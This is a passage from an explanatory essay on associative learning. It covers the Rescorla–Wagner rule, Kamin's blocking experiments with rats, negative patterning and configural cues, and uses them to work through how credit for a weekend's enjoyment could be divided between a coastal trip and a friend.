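If joint weekends become more common in the mixture, the prediction for them improves. When they are ten times as common as each of the others, the weights are about 4.86 and 3.86. As their share approaches 100 per cent, the weights approach 5 and 4, which is the Shapley division.

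This result depends on solitary trips and visits at home being equally rare, so it doesn't show that a learning system discovers the Shapley value for itself. If solitary trips are twice as common as visits at home, the weights approach 4 and 5 instead. More generally, the coast's share of the surplus approaches the number of visits at home divided by the total number of visits at home and solitary trips. In this case k therefore depends on how often the person does each, and changing those frequencies could produce any k between 0 and 1.

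Gershman describes a more sophisticated learner that tracks its uncertainty and would reach different weights from the same diary. After many joint weekends, it has learned that the two weights add up to 9 but not what each one is, so a larger weight for one implies a smaller weight for the other. If it then learns that the coast alone is worth 2, it raises the friend's weight to about 7. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would leave the friend's weight at 4.5, because the friend was absent from the solitary trips.

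### Noise, light and shock

Experiments on animals show that the order of training matters. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained rats to press a bar for food. He then sounded a noise, turned on a light or did both for three minutes before giving them a brief electric shock. Rats that have learned to expect a shock press the bar less. Kamin measured this by dividing the presses during the signal by the total presses during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing.

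All the groups below took the same test, in which the light came on without the noise.

| Training | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with both | 0.05 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with both | 0.45 |
| 8 with both, then 16 with noise | 0.25 |
| 24 with noise | 0.44 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with both and a stronger shock | 0.14 |

Eight trials in which a shock followed a noise and a light together were normally enough to make rats fear the light. But if the rats had already learned that the noise predicted the shock, they learned almost nothing about the light from the same eight trials. Kamin called this blocking. Rats that had the same 24 trials in the opposite order, with the eight combined trials first, feared the light more, so how much they learned about the light depended on the order of the trials as well as on how often the shock followed the light.

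The rats did notice the light. When Kamin first added it to a familiar noise, the median ratio across 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15. Kamin suggested that animals learn about a signal only when what follows is surprising. The Rescorla–Wagner rule represents this surprise as an error term. If the noise already predicts the whole shock, the error is zero and the light's weight does not change.

Blocking would be complete in the weekend example only if the joint weekend were worth 2, the same as the coast alone. The friend's weight would then stay at 0 if the coast came first. The actual weekend is more like the experiment with the stronger shock, because adding the friend raises the value from 2 to 9. The learning rule splits the resulting error equally between the friend and the coast.

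Kamin also showed that the weights can depend on how noticeable a signal is. When the light and a loud noise came together before a shock, rats learned to fear both. When the noise was much quieter, they feared the light but hardly reacted to the noise (the median ratio was 0.42), although every shock had followed both. In the weekend example, the weight on a dramatic coastline might similarly grow faster than the weight on a quiet friend, even if the pleasure depended equally on both.

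*Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* (2015) reports that blocking also occurs in crickets. Crickets that had already learned to associate a visual pattern with a reward did not come to prefer an odour that later accompanied the pattern, whereas crickets without that training did. But blocking doesn't always occur. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (2016) found it in mice, but a visual signal needed prolonged training before it would block another one. Maes and others failed to reproduce blocking in 15 attempts, which Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, blames on their methods, including the choice of signals and the reliance on a single control procedure.

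Researchers also disagree about why blocking happens. Pearce and Bouton describe a theory in which animals pay less attention to signals that predict poorly, so each signal can have its own error. Both explanations have evidence behind them, and Pearce and Bouton think blocking probably has more than one cause. Kamin's results are therefore strong evidence that earlier training affects what animals learn about a signal, but weaker evidence that their brains follow the exact arithmetic used for the coast and the friend.

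### Cues for combinations

Animals can also learn things that two additive weights can't represent. Suppose a light or a noise alone leads to food, but the two together lead to no food. An additive learner that gives each a positive weight would expect the most food from the combination, because the sum is higher than either weight. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes that both humans and animals can learn to solve such problems, which psychologists call negative patterning.

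Negative patterning is better evidence of an interaction than a positive surplus. Weights of 4 and 3 get the size of the weekend's values wrong but rank the plans correctly, with the joint weekend first and the coast alone second. An experimenter who saw only a stronger response to the combination might suspect that the scale of the responses produced the surplus. In negative patterning, adding the noise helps when there is no light and hurts when there is one. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed that no change of scale can remove an interaction with such a reversal.

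To explain such results, psychologists added configural cues, which are present only when a particular combination of other cues is present. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) compares them to the interaction terms in a regression. A learner with weights for the coast, the friend and their combination can represent the weekend's value exactly. If it experiences all three plans often enough, in mixed order, the weights settle at 2, 1 and 6, the same numbers we got when we left the surplus undivided.

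But a cue for the combination doesn't necessarily end up with the surplus. If all three learning rates are equal and the person has only ever had joint weekends, each weight will be 3. If solitary trips came first, the weights will be about 4.33 for the coast and 2.33 for each of the others. The combination might also have a different learning rate. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* (2025) compares models of how people learn to predict outcomes, including one with a separate learning rate for configural cues. If the combination's rate were half that of the other two cues, joint weekends alone would give it a weight of 1.8 and the others 3.6 each.

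The same model also treats the setting as a cue, so we can add a cue for having a free weekend, which is present even when the person sees nobody and goes nowhere. With this cue but none for the combination, mixed training on all four plans in equal numbers gives −1.5 for the free weekend, 5 for the coast and 4 for the friend. Without the free-weekend cue, the same experiences give 4 for the coast and 3 for the friend, because no cue is present on empty weekends and the model learns nothing from them.

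### What a reading of the weights would explain

Suppose a researcher can read the weights in a person's brain and finds only two, 5 for the coast and 4 for the friend. These weights explain a good deal about the person's behaviour. The coast contributes more than the friend to the guess that makes the joint weekend attractive. The thought of going to the coast alone also has a valence guess of 5, so the person may go alone and expect a much better weekend than they will have, since its actual value is 2.

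As with Shapley credits of 5 and 4, the researcher couldn't tell from the weights alone whether there was any surplus. The person might have learned these weights by trying each ingredient alone and then both together, while someone else learned the same weights from weekends with no surplus. Their brains would value every plan identically until one person took a disappointing trip alone.

By recording the errors as well as the weights, the researcher could detect the surplus and measure its size. After the mixed training that led to weights of 4 and 3, joint weekends keep turning out 2 better than predicted, and each ingredient alone keeps turning out 2 worse. Subtracting the two single-ingredient errors from the joint error gives 2 − (−2) − (−2) = 6, which is the surplus. But the errors would not show how to divide the surplus between the coast and the friend.

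By changing the weights, the brain has in a sense already divided the surplus. The division is a physical fact, but one about how the brain keeps its estimates. A different learning rate or an earlier solitary trip would have led to another division, and the joint weekend would have been just as enjoyable. On Byrnes's view, even thinking can change the weights without new experience, because switching attention quickly between a liked and a disliked aspect of a plan tends to make their valences more alike.

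The weights may also fail to explain the valence when the choice is made. If imagining an evening with the friend triggers an innate social drive, that drive can override the guess. We would then need to know how the drive responds to the friend and the coast together, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it responds linearly.

Even a perfectly linear valence with no overrides would not always divide credit for the decision to go between the coast and the friend. Suppose the coast has a weight of 4, the friend has a weight of 3, and giving up paid work for the weekend has a weight of −5. The coast alone gives a valence of 4 − 5 = −1, and the friend alone gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the person would turn down either plan. Together they give 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and the person goes. The coast and the friend contribute separately to the valence, but the decision needed both, just as Northcott's reaction needed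 both bolts of lightning, whatever energy each one carried.
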